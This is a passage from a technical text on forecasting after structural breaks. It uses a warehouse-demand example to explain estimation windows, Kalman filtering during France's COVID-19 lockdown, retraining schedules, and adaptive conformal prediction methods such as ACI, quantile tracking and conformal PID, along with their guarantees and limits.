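If the effect of temperature on orders has changed, an intercept correction will not fix the forecast, and the analyst has to re-estimate the model. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) studies how far back the data should go. Data from before the break bias the estimates towards the old relation, but discarding them makes the estimates noisier.

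The simplest case is re-estimating a mean from v days after the break and p days before it. The mean squared error of the next forecast is

σ² + σ²/(v + p) + δ²[p/(v + p)]²

With σ = 1, the best p is v/(2δ²v − 1) if 2δ²v is greater than 1. Otherwise it is best to keep all the old data. For the warehouse after four days at the new level, with 99 older days available, this gives:

| Rise in mean demand (thousands) | Error with all the data | Error with new data only | Error with best window | Old days in best window |
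|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.07 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.93 | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.71 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |

Pesaran and Timmermann prove a more general version for regression models whose inputs are independent of the errors. The best window contains a larger share of old data when the break is small, when it is recent, and when the data became noisier at the break, because the less noisy old data are then relatively informative.

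Re-estimating a model takes more new data when it has more coefficients. The warehouse's model has about eight: an intercept, six weekday differences and a temperature effect. Re-estimating all of them on 16 new days adds at least 8/16 = 0.5 to the mean squared error, whereas correcting the intercept alone adds 1/16. An intercept correction therefore works much sooner than full re-estimation after a pure location shift. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008), in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*, add that re-estimating after a shift in the long-run level can make a model lose the long-run relation between its variables.

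The best window depends on the date and size of the break, and both are hard to estimate when the break is recent. In 5,000 simulations of each of several kinds of break, Pesaran and Timmermann found that choosing the window from estimates of both generally gave slightly larger errors than using all the data since the estimated break. For one small break at observation 25, the average estimated date was observation 16. The best practical method in that case was to average the forecasts from many windows without trying to date the break. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) also concludes that no fully satisfactory way to choose the window seems to exist. Once there are enough new data to measure the break well, using only those data is sensible anyway.

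Automatic methods choose a window by comparing candidates directly. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 250 observations before a break and 250 after it. An average over all 500 misses the new mean by half the shift, which adds about a quarter of the squared shift to the expected loss. The method rejects the longer window if this added loss exceeds a threshold. In simulations of economic forecasting models, *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) finds that choosing the window this way can cut root mean squared errors by at least 28% relative to the full sample when relations change, and loses little accuracy when they don't.

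Many breaks are too small to be worth correcting. A test with several hundred observations can detect a shift that a forecaster should ignore, because correcting for it would add more error from noise than it would remove from bias. In *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, Boot and Pick (2019) designed a test for whether modelling a break improves the forecast. They applied it to many macroeconomic series and found far fewer breaks that matter for forecasting than standard tests indicate.

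### Letting the coefficients drift: French electricity in lockdown

The Kalman filter updates coefficients after every observation instead of choosing a window. For a single level, with estimate θ̂ and latest forecast error e, the update is

θ̂_{t+1} = θ̂_t + K_t e_t, where K_t = P_t/(P_t + σ²)

P_{t+1} = (1 − K_t)P_t + Q_t

P is the variance of the estimate, and Q is the variance of the level's daily change. With Q = 0, the filter computes a plain average of all the data, so after 99 stable days K is about 1/100, and the estimate would need another 99 days to cover half of the warehouse's jump. With a constant positive Q, K settles at a fixed value, and the filter becomes exponential smoothing.

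An analyst who knows the date of the break can make Q large on that day alone. Setting Q to 1 on day 100 makes K about 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 on successive days. The mean squared error falls to 1.5 after one day and 1.2 after four, matching the best partial correction.

*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) tested this approach on half-hourly electricity demand. The base model, trained on data from 2012 to August 2019, is a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up smooth effects of temperature and time of year and uses demand from the day and week before. The Kalman filter keeps the shape of each effect and adjusts only a multiplier for it, which leaves about ten coefficients to update. Obst and colleagues ran the filter with Q at zero ("static") or at a small constant ("dynamic"), with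 and without a large Q at the start of the lockdown.

They also tried fine-tuning, in which the model starts from its old coefficients and takes 50 to 100 small steps towards fitting the new data. Another version used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. They measured how the coefficients of an Italian model had changed, scaled the changes to French demand, and added them to the French model before any French lockdown data existed.

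The table shows mean absolute percentage errors, with root mean squared errors in megawatts in brackets:

| Forecast | 1 Sept. 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM, not adapted | 1.39% (1,085) | 4.83% (2,961) | 3.12% (1,753) |
| Kalman, static | 1.38% (1,077) | 4.81% (2,923) | 2.85% (1,588) |
| Kalman, dynamic | 1.26% (979) | 3.66% (2,351) | 1.89% (1,002) |
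| Kalman, static with break | – | 2.79% (1,954) | 1.59% (855) |
| Kalman, dynamic with break | – | 2.73% (1,902) | 1.62% (854) |
| Fine-tuned on French data | – | 2.78% (1,917) | 1.80% (938) |
| Italian changes only | – | 4.11% (2,364) | 6.09% (2,713) |
| Weighted combination | 1.28% (1,005) | 2.54% (1,636) | 1.49% (766) |

The static filter barely improved on the original model in the first month, because seven years of data had made its updates tiny. Specifying the break in the filter cut its error from 4.81% to 2.79%, a much larger gain than making it dynamic. This was possible because the date of the lockdown was known, but few breaks have a known date. The dynamic filter without a specified break is therefore a better guide to the accuracy an analyst could expect after an unannounced change.

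Lockdown changed the weekly pattern of demand as well as lowering its level. The original model had learned that Monday demand is well above Sunday demand, but in lockdown every day looked like a Saturday. Fine-tuning lowered the coefficient linking Monday to the day before and raised the one for Saturday, which no single intercept correction could have done.

The Italian changes were most useful at the start. On 16 and 17 March, forecasts that used them had a root mean squared error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the dynamic filter with a break and 3,005 for the original model. By the second period, these forecasts were worse than no adaptation because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. The weighted combination gave them less weight as their errors grew.

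That combination also included a forecast that treated every day as a Saturday. On its own, its error in the first month was 6.09%, the worst of all the methods. But leaving it out raised the combination's error from 2.54% to 3.01%, because the Saturday forecast was too low when the others were too high. All the models used observed temperatures instead of forecast ones, so errors in real use would have been somewhat larger.

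### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

Full retraining also takes money, computing time and staff attention. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the best schedule as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of errors, given how accuracy will change. In the warehouse example, the best schedule depends on the kind of change. Suppose one retraining fully repairs the model and costs as much as the errors from ten days of forecasts with a bias of 1.

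If demand drifts in random daily steps with a standard deviation of 0.1, the extra squared error grows by 0.01 a day. Retraining every T days then gives an average daily loss of 10/T from retraining plus 0.005T from drift, and the total is lowest at about 45 days. If demand instead jumps by 1 every 1,000 days on average, the best interval is 141 days. Over 1,000 days, the combined loss from retraining and undetected bias then equals about 141 days of biased forecasts. Retraining on alarms from a CUSUM with h = 6.7 reduces this to about 26 days, made up of 13.6 for the delay, 10 for the retraining and 2 for false alarms. Alarms work better for rare jumps because most scheduled retrainings would have no jump to correct, whereas under steady drift there is always some error to correct.

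Forecasts of stable retail demand seem to need little retraining. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten models, each trained on thousands of products at once, on daily Walmart sales and weekly online sales. Over a year without retraining, point forecasts lost less than 5% of their accuracy for nearly all the models, and probabilistic forecasts lost at most 5% or 6%. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%. For daily forecasts at a retailer of Walmart's size, Zanotti estimates that the average computing cost falls from about $750,000 with weekly retraining to almost $250,000 with none.

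But the sales data had no strong drift, as Zanotti acknowledges. Many of the models also used recent sales as inputs, so their forecasts could adjust to changes in demand without retraining. The results support retraining less often when drift is weak, but they don't show what to do after a break.

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares retraining a model every year with acting on alarms over nine years. It measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Yearly retraining had an AUC of 0.661 and cost 45 units, while acting on alarms had an AUC of 0.641 and cost 12. The study counts 5 units for a retraining and 1 for a recalibration, so the one retraining and two recalibrations it lists for the alarm approach should total 7 units, not 12. With either total, acting on alarms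 avoided most of the cost of yearly retraining and was slightly less accurate.

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, reached a less favourable verdict on alarms. The study allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per stream and included the time needed to train and install a new model. On artificial streams of 10,000 cases, with a change halfway through and a model that stayed frozen between retrainings, average accuracy after the change was:

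| When the model retrains | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN raises an alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Schedules also did best on average on two real datasets, of network intrusions and loan defaults. The error threshold failed mostly because false alarms used up the allowed retrainings. When new models arrived quickly, the threshold triggered 11.7 retrainings on average before the change and none after it. ADWIN, by contrast, left much of its allowance unused. Schedules can skip retrainings if the interval is shorter than the time a retraining takes. When retrainings were scheduled every 500 steps but each took 520, every second one was skipped.

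The error threshold may have failed more because of its setting than because of a general problem with alarms. Dasari set it at an error rate of 27%, against a normal rate of 23.8%, and measured errors over the last 200 cases. If errors are independent, the error rate over 200 cases has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so about one window in seven would exceed the threshold by chance. A threshold set to control the false-alarm rate would have left more retrainings for the real change. A better threshold would not fix another problem with alarms, which is that a model retrained soon after a change learns mostly from data that came before it.

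The retraining policy hardly mattered when the model also made a small update after every case. With these updates, accuracy after the change on the artificial streams was about 77% whether the model retrained on a schedule, on an alarm or never. Dasari tested only a linear model that received each outcome immediately, so the result may not hold for large neural networks or when outcomes arrive late.

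## Feedback that holds average bias and interval coverage to a target

Some feedback rules bring the average forecast error, or the share of outcomes outside the prediction intervals, close to a chosen target over a long enough period, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic, which also show how long the period must be. By contrast, an analyst who corrects a forecast by the average of its last four errors has to assume something about the noise to know whether the correction will help.

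### Adaptive conformal inference

The starting point is split conformal prediction, which builds an interval by ranking past errors. The analyst computes the absolute error of each forecast on data not used to fit the model. With 99 such errors at the warehouse, a 90% interval extends above and below the forecast by the 90th smallest error. If all orderings of these errors and the next one are equally likely, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest. This works for any model and any distribution of errors, but only while new errors resemble old ones. After the jump on day 100, the interval's half-width stays near 1.645 and coverage drops to about 74%.

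Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let misses change the rank. Write α for the target miss rate, here 0.1, and α_t for the miss rate that the analyst uses to choose the half-width on day t. With α_t = 0.05, for example, the half-width is the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th. After each outcome, adaptive conformal inference (ACI) makes the update

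α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss.

To prove the guarantee, note first that α_t cannot go far. Below 0, the interval contains every possible value, so the next outcome is a hit and α_t rises. Above 1, the interval is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and α_t falls. Each update is smaller than γ, so α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T days and rearranging gives

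average miss rate − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT)

The gap between the average miss rate and the target is therefore at most

[max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ] / (γT)

Nothing in the argument involves probability, so it holds even if an opponent picks the outcomes.

With α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound after 1,000 days is 0.18, which is too loose to be much use when the target is 0.1. It drops to about 0.02 after 10,000 days, or after 1,000 days if γ is 0.05. However, the 0.18 is so large mainly because it allows for too few misses as well as too many. Excess misses lower α_t, which can fall only from 0.1 to −0.005, so the warehouse can never have more than 0.105/0.005 = 21 misses beyond the target. This limits the miss rate over 1,000 days to 12.1%.

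The same equation gives the number of extra misses before the intervals adjust to the jump. If nobody corrects the forecast, a 90% interval now needs a half-width of about 2.29, which errors before the jump exceeded on only 2.2% of days. Moving α_t from 0.1 to 0.022 therefore takes about 16 misses beyond the target with γ = 0.005, but fewer than 2 with γ = 0.05. If misses came at their average rate, the daily chance of a miss would take about 120 days to fall from 26% to 15% with the smaller step and about 12 days with the larger one.

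But the larger step makes the intervals erratic. When α_t is near 0.022, a single miss lowers it to −0.023, and the interval is infinite for the next five days. Even before the jump, α_t would vary around 0.1 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.05, compared with 0.015 for the smaller step.

For one model of a changing environment, Gibbs and Candès derive a bound on the squared error in coverage. The bound is smallest when γ = √(2D), where D is the average daily change in the ideal α_t. If the warehouse's demand switched between its old and new levels every 1,000 days on average, the formula would give a γ of about 0.012. Few analysts could use the formula, because few know how often demand will jump.

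Gibbs and Candès (2021) forecast the volatility of 12 stocks and showed four for which fixed 90% intervals clearly failed. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, fixed intervals missed the volatility of the 2008 financial crisis, while ACI's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range that independent misses at a 10% rate would produce. This depended on dividing each error by the predicted volatility, without which ACI's coverage swung much more widely. They also replayed the 2020 US election night, with about 3,000 counties reporting from east to west. Fixed intervals lost coverage when reporting moved to a new time zone, but ACI kept coverage near 90%.

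### Tracking the half-width directly

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, adjust the half-width q_t itself instead of a rank:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α)

They call this quantile tracking. With a step size η of 0.1 thousand orders, a miss widens the warehouse's interval by 90 orders on each side, and a hit narrows it by 10. Adding up the updates gives

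number of misses − αT = (q_{T+1} − q_1) / η

The number of misses beyond the target equals the net change in the half-width divided by the step size η. After the jump, the half-width has to grow from 1.645 to 2.29, so the warehouse has about 6.4 excess misses, whatever path the half-width takes. If no error ever exceeds some limit B, the half-width can't rise far above B, because every outcome would then be a hit and the half-width would shrink. The miss rate over T forecasts is therefore within (B + η)/(ηT) of the target. The analyst doesn't need to know B to run the rule.

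ACI is quantile tracking applied to ranks. Ranks lie between 0 and 1 however large the errors are, so ACI's guarantee holds even for unbounded errors, but sometimes only because ACI produces infinite intervals. In forecasts of Amazon's share price, it often produced them at a step size of 0.1. Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested a version of ACI whose intervals could not exceed the largest error so far. With an autoregressive forecast and default steps, ACI and quantile tracking both covered 89.8% of outcomes, but their average widths were 44.9 and 28.4. With larger steps, the widths were closer, at 19.5 and 17.6.

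Restoring coverage does not correct the forecast. The warehouse's interval now has a half-width of 2.29, which is 39% wider than before the jump, and nearly all the misses are still days when orders exceed the top of the interval. This happens on 10% of days, twice as often as before the jump.

Tracking the two ends separately, each with a 5% target, would eventually solve this by moving both ends up by 1, which would return the interval to its old width. But the lower end can move up only after hits, by 0.05η = 0.005 a day, so it would need more than 200 days, much longer than correcting the forecast would take.

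### Removing the average bias

Let e_t be the error of the original forecast and θ_t the correction that the analyst adds to it. The corrected error is e_t − θ_t, and the rule is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η(e_t − θ_t)

This is exponential smoothing of the model's errors, a running form of intercept correction. By the same summation,

average corrected error = (θ_{T+1} − θ_1) / (ηT)

After the jump, the correction moves from about 0 to about 1. With η = 0.3, the corrected errors therefore add up to about 3,300 orders, the same total as when the forecast used exponential smoothing. The average over 1,000 days is 3.3 orders a day.

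When η is at most 1, θ_t is a weighted average of its starting value and past errors, which limits the average bias. If θ_t starts at zero and no error exceeds b, the average bias is at most b/(ηT). With b = 5 thousand orders, the limit is 17 orders a day over 1,000 days. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) proves a looser bound, about 41 orders a day here, that also covers step sizes between 1 and 2. The paper's introduction prints the update with e_t in place of e_t − θ_t, which would add 300 orders to the warehouse's correction every day after the jump, indefinitely. The update in the paper's main theory is correct.

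The "gradient" in "gradient equilibrium" is the slope of a loss. The slope of half the squared error is the corrected error with its sign reversed, so an average slope of zero means no average bias. Quantile tracking uses the quantile loss. For a 90% interval, this loss is 0.9 times the shortfall when the half-width is too small and 0.1 times the excess when it is too large. Its slope is −0.9 after a miss and 0.1 after a hit, so the average slope is zero when one outcome in ten is a miss.

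Researchers in online learning more often aim for low regret, which means a total loss close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that neither property implies the other. In one simulation with independent normal outcomes and η = 0.2, the average bias went to zero, but the regret per observation did not, because the correction kept reacting to noise. Reacting to noise raises the mean squared error by about 11% for as long as the rule runs.

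The analyst can also keep a separate correction for each group. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this by ethnicity and by marital status for forecasts of patients' length of stay, using hospital records from Boston. The theory guarantees that each group's average bias approaches zero as the number of patients in the group grows. But each correction uses only its own group's data. If the warehouse kept a separate correction for each day of the week, the jump would cause 3,300 unplanned orders for each of the seven, or about 23,000 in all.

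Elo ratings, which rank chess players and language models, follow the same arithmetic. Each game changes a player's rating by a constant times the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If the constant is 20 and there are no draws, a player whose rating has risen by 100 points has won exactly five more games than predicted.

### Integral control and conformal PID

Quantile tracking seems to use only the latest outcome, but its updates add up to

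q_{t+1} = q_1 + η × (sum of err − α over all days so far)

The half-width therefore depends on the total of past excess misses. Engineers call this integral control. If a heater's power depends only on the current gap between the room temperature and the setting, the room stays slightly too cold in winter, because the heater would switch off without a gap. A controller that adds up the gap over time raises the power until the gap is gone. Similarly, the warehouse's half-width keeps growing after the jump as long as misses exceed 10% on average.

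Conformal PID control adds two parts to quantile tracking. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three parts of a standard industrial controller. Quantile tracking is the proportional part, because it changes the half-width each day in proportion to the latest coverage error.

The integral part adds a further correction that depends on the total number of excess misses. This correction is small when the total is small and becomes infinite when the total reaches a ceiling, which forces the next outcome to be a hit. The total therefore never exceeds the ceiling by more than one miss, even if the errors are unbounded. The ceiling rises with time, but more slowly than the number of days. In the version Angelopoulos and colleagues use, the ceiling after t days is proportional to t/log t, so the limit on the excess miss rate falls slowly. A setting that limits this rate to 5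 percentage points by day 1,000 still allows about 2.5 points by day 1,000,000.

A standard derivative part reacts to how fast the error is changing. Conformal PID replaces it with a second model, the scorecaster, which forecasts the size of the next error. If the warehouse's errors were larger on Mondays, a scorecaster could widen Monday's interval in advance. Under mild conditions, the coverage guarantee holds for any scorecaster, because the integral part corrects for its errors.

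In the 2023 experiments on Google's share price, which used a deliberately small step size, adding the integral part made coverage steadier for most of the series. Coverage began to oscillate towards the end, probably because the integral part adds up misses over the whole history, so old hits can offset recent misses.

The scorecaster helped most where the original forecasts' errors followed a predictable pattern. For electricity demand in New South Wales, a neural network predicted demand a whole day at a time and missed regular variation within the day. ACI and conformal PID both covered about 90% of outcomes. With demand scaled from 0 to 1, ACI's intervals had a median width of 0.43, and at least a tenth of them were infinite. Conformal PID's intervals had an average width of 0.17. Angelopoulos and colleagues caution that gains this large require an imperfect original forecast. If the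 errors have no pattern, a scorecaster only adds noise.

They also applied conformal PID to forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead, with a coverage target of 80%. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the intervals used for the official US forecasts missed the actual number of deaths eight times. Conformal PID missed it three times, because its scorecaster was also trained on errors from other states. Over the full two years, coverage rose only from 82% to 86%, while the average interval width grew 37%, from 625 deaths to 858. The original intervals had already met the target on average, so conformal PID mainly improved coverage during the wave.

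### Choosing the step size

A large step reduces excess misses after a shift but adds noise at all other times. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that some such drawback is unavoidable when the long-run target is very tight. To avoid choosing a single step, one can run several copies of ACI with different steps and combine them. AgACI, from *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022), weights the copies by their past quantile losses, separately for the lower and upper ends of the interval.

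DtACI, introduced in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), uses a weighted average of the copies' values of α_t instead. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes how the weights are updated. After each outcome, the method finds the miss rate at which the interval would only just have contained that outcome. It reduces the weight of copies whose α_t was far from that rate. It then redistributes a small share of the total weight equally, so a copy with a large step can regain weight quickly when a shift comes after a long quiet period.

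A strongly adaptive method runs copies that differ in starting date instead of step size. It starts a new copy every day and runs each for a limited time, so some copies have seen only data from after a recent shift. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives each copy's lifetime as a constant times the largest power of two that divides the number of its starting day. A copy that starts on day 100 runs for 4 times the constant, and one that starts on day 128 runs for 128 times the constant. *AdaptiveConformal* (2023) explains that the newer copies can react quickly and gain weight after a rapid shift.

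The appeal of this method is a guarantee for every window of time, not just for the whole history. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) proves that the regret over any window of k days is at most

15D√(k(log T + 1))

where D is the largest possible half-width. But this guarantee is weak at ordinary lengths. For a window of 100 days in a history of 1,000, the bound is 422D, while the quantile loss over 100 days cannot exceed 90D. The bound becomes informative only for windows of more than about 2,400 days, so the case for the method on shorter windows has to come from experiments.

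Learning the step size does not always help either. *RareCP* (2026) compares several methods on hourly electricity data with an 80% coverage target. With forecasts from the TiRex model, ACI covered 80% of outcomes with an average interval width of 0.13 standard deviations of the series. DtACI, which learns the step size, covered 78% with a width of 0.17. RareCP, the study's own method, covered 80% with a width of 0.12.

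### A mixture of PID controllers

Conformal PID has several settings to choose, and two controllers with the same coverage can have different widths. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, therefore run 343 controllers side by side and average their half-widths. Each controller responds to its own hits and misses. It gains weight when it has a low loss, defined as

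width / normal width + λ × (1 after a miss, 0 after a hit)

The multiplier λ rises by 0.018 whenever the combined interval misses the outcome and otherwise falls by 0.002, but never below zero. This extra feedback is necessary because the combined interval can contain the outcome even when many controllers' intervals miss it. For example, if two equally weighted controllers have half-widths of 1 and 3, the combined half-width is 2, so an error of 1.5 falls outside the first controller's interval but inside the combined one.

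Summing the updates to λ shows that the average miss rate after T days is at most α + λ_T/(0.02T). If λ is 0.2 after 1,000 days, the miss rate has been at most 11%. But λ only moves weight between controllers and doesn't directly widen any interval. The long-run guarantee, unlike ACI's, therefore requires assuming that a high λ brings the chance of a miss below the target.

Liu and colleagues compared this mixture, PID-Expert, with earlier methods at a 90% target. The simulated outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast is always zero. The last two rows use the average of six forecasting models. Each cell gives coverage and average width:

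| Data | DtACI | AgACI | Conformal PID | PID-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no shift | 90.0%, 3.30 | 90.0%, 3.30 | 90.0%, 3.41 | 90.0%, 3.34 |
| Simulated, smooth shift | 90.6%, 5.80 | 90.3%, 5.69 | 89.9%, 5.08 | 89.7%, 4.98 |
| Simulated, jumps | 90.3%, 4.53 | 90.1%, 4.44 | 90.0%, 4.26 | 89.9%, 4.17 |
| Bike hire (rides per hour) | 89.6%, 446 | 90.0%, 462 | 89.9%, 478 | 89.6%, 446 |
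| Electricity (thousand kWh) | 90.0%, 84.4 | 90.1%, 84.5 | 90.0%, 86.9 | 90.0%, 84.0 |

Coverage is close to the target in every case, so the methods differ mainly in width. Without a shift, the ideal width is 3.29, and conformal PID's intervals are almost 4% wider. In the series with jumps, the mean alternates between −1.5 and 1.5 in the middle third and stays near zero otherwise. An analyst who knew the size of every jump and kept the forecast at zero would need an average width of about 4.12 for 90% coverage throughout. PID-Expert's average width is within about 1% of that, and DtACI's is within 10%.

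The narrower intervals cover fewer outcomes just after a jump. In the worst window of 500 outcomes, PID-Expert covered 87.3% on average, compared with 88.8% for conformal PID and 86.1% for DtACI. In the simulations, methods can also restore coverage by widening the interval when it would be better to move it. While the mean is 1.5 or −1.5, a 90% interval centred on zero has to be 5.56 wide, but one centred on the mean needs to be only 3.29 wide. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the choice of method would matter if a bias correction were also running.

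On real data, PID-Expert, the newest method, has little advantage over the older ones. Its intervals were 5% to 7% narrower than conformal PID's for bike hire and 2% to 3% narrower for electricity, but DtACI did about as well as PID-Expert on both datasets. The version of AgACI in this comparison averages values of α_t instead of interval endpoints, so its results may differ from those of the original.

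Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, tested simpler methods on more than 3,000 monthly sales series, forecasting 12 months ahead with a 90% target. ACI met the coverage target, while three methods without feedback from misses fell short. Sabashvili also ranked the methods by an interval score, which is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Split conformal prediction, with recent errors ranked separately for each number of months ahead, came first, followed by the forecasting model's own normal intervals and then ACI. The differences among these three were statistically significant only after Sabashvili added more series.

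Ten years of monthly sales contain only 120 outcomes, far too few for ACI's guarantee to be useful. With γ = 0.005, the bound on the gap between the miss rate and its target is 1.5, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 1. A rolling record of recent errors already adapts to slow changes, so the guarantee is the only advantage that feedback would add.

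## What feedback cannot bound

The guarantees for average bias and coverage hold for any sequence of outcomes, but they limit only the average over the whole history. Errors on a single day, in a single month or for one kind of case can be much worse than that average, and holding the average very close to its target can make some of them worse.

### The first error after a shift

The warehouse's forecast for day 100 can use outcomes only up to day 99. Suppose two warehouses have identical records up to that point, but on day 100 mean demand rises by 1 in one and falls by 1 in the other. A feedback rule applies the same correction c in both, so the mean errors are 1 − c and −1 − c. Whatever the step size, at least one of these errors has an absolute value of 1 or more.

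The analyst can allow for the first error by widening the intervals in advance, but they then have to stay wide every day. To keep 90% coverage on the day of a jump of 1, the half-width must always be 2.29 instead of 1.645, and the intervals then cover about 98% of outcomes before any jump. For a jump of 2, the half-width has to be double 1.645. It is usually less wasteful to use information from outside the warehouse's own errors, such as a large customer's advance notice or, for the French electricity forecasts, Italy's earlier lockdown.

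### Long runs of misses

Suppose the errors suddenly grow so that every outcome lies 2 thousand orders beyond the end of the interval. Quantile tracking, which adjusts the half-width directly, uses a step of 0.05 and a target miss rate of 10%. Each miss adds 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 thousand orders to the half-width, so the interval misses 45 outcomes in a row before it is wide enough.

The guarantee still holds. The half-width has grown by 2.025, which corresponds to 2.025/0.05 = 40.5 misses beyond the target. This equals the 45 misses minus the 4.5 that the target allows in 45 days. If the miss rate is on target outside those 45 days, the average is 14% over 1,000 days and 10.4% over 10,000.

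If the errors then become small again, every outcome falls inside the oversized interval, and the half-width shrinks by 0.005 a day until it returns to its starting value after 405 days. The miss rate over the full 450 days is exactly 10%, even though all the misses came in the first 45 days.

A step of 0.5 would shorten the run to five misses, but on ordinary days each miss would widen the interval by 450 orders on each side. Running several copies with different steps or starting dates is a compromise, although the guarantees for short windows are weak, as the previous section showed. The analyst could also reset the half-width to the size of the latest errors after three misses in a row, which would happen by chance only about once in 1,100 days if misses were independent. This would add a small detector to the feedback rule, with its own false alarms and delay.

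### Correct coverage from useless intervals

A rule can ignore the data and still have exactly 90% coverage if it issues an infinite interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* points out that alternating in this way satisfies the usual coverage bound whatever the outcomes. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) states more generally that long-run coverage ensures neither reliable coverage at any one time nor informative intervals.

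The trick shows up in the quantile loss. Suppose no error at the warehouse exceeds 5, so a half-width of 5 covers every error, just as an infinite one would. Alternating between 5 and 0 then gives an average daily loss of 0.45, while a constant half-width of 1.645 gives about 0.13. This difference persists, so the regret grows in proportion to the number of days.

But low regret doesn't guarantee coverage either. If someone foresaw the size of each error and set the half-width one order short of it, the loss would be almost zero, but every outcome would fall outside the interval. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, show that low regret does imply coverage when outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and the rule ignores the inputs. Once the rule uses the inputs, low regret no longer implies coverage,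 even for independent draws, because the inputs can link the half-width to the outcome.

They therefore consider a stricter requirement, threshold-calibrated coverage, which requires that 90% of outcomes fall inside the interval on the days with any given half-width. The alternating rule fails this test, with 100% coverage on nine days in ten and 0% on the others. Under mild conditions, this requirement is equivalent to low swap regret, which means that no other fixed half-width would have done much better on the days with any given half-width. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) shows that another strengthened form of regret, linearized regret, also implies coverage. Linearized regret replaces each day's loss with a straight line with the same slope at the chosen half-width.

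### Coverage for a given input or group

Suppose a tenth of the warehouse's days are hot, and errors on those days have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. A single half-width of 1.81 then gives 90% coverage overall, but 93% on ordinary days and 63% on hot ones. A manager who needs the forecast mainly in heatwaves would reasonably want 90% on hot days too, or even at every temperature.

Coverage at every exact temperature is impossible without assumptions about how temperature affects orders. Suppose a method guaranteed 90% coverage at every temperature, and the process changed so that orders were always a million within a tiny range around, say, 21.37 degrees. If the range is narrow enough, the past records almost certainly contain no day in it, so the method issues the same interval as before. To meet the guarantee, that interval must contain a million at least 90% of the time. The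 same argument works for any other number of orders.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this as a theorem for inputs that vary continuously, and *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that such intervals therefore have infinite expected length. The theorem holds even for independent draws from an unchanging process, so feedback cannot remove this limit.

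A fixed list of groups is more manageable. If the groups don't overlap, the analyst can run a separate tracker for each. For overlapping groups, such as hot days and Mondays, Ramalingam and colleagues analyse a rule that gives each group i its own number θ_i. The half-width on any day is the sum of the numbers for the groups that the day belongs to. After the outcome, the rule adds η(err_t − α) to each of those numbers. Adding up the updates gives, for each group,

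misses in the group − α × days in the group = (change in θ_i) / η

The same identity holds as for a single tracker, but the numbers are harder to keep within limits because one can keep rising while another falls and their sum stays about right. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that after T days every number is at most a constant times √T. The limit on a group's excess miss rate is therefore proportional to √T divided by the number of days in the group. For a group that contains 1% of days, this ratio is 1 after 10,000 days and 0.1 after a million, so the guarantee is useless for rare groups in runs of ordinary length. In their experiments with yes-or-no groups, the numbers stayed well below the theorem's bound, and they conjecture that a better bound exists for such groups.

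Separate trackers, like separate bias corrections, multiply the errors caused by a shift that affects every group. With a step of 0.1 and a tracker for each day of the week, the warehouse's jump causes about 45 misses beyond the target, instead of 6.4 with a single tracker. *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) compares methods on 25 and 50 groups by the coverage of the worst group and the longest run of misses in any group. These measures reveal such failures better than average coverage does.

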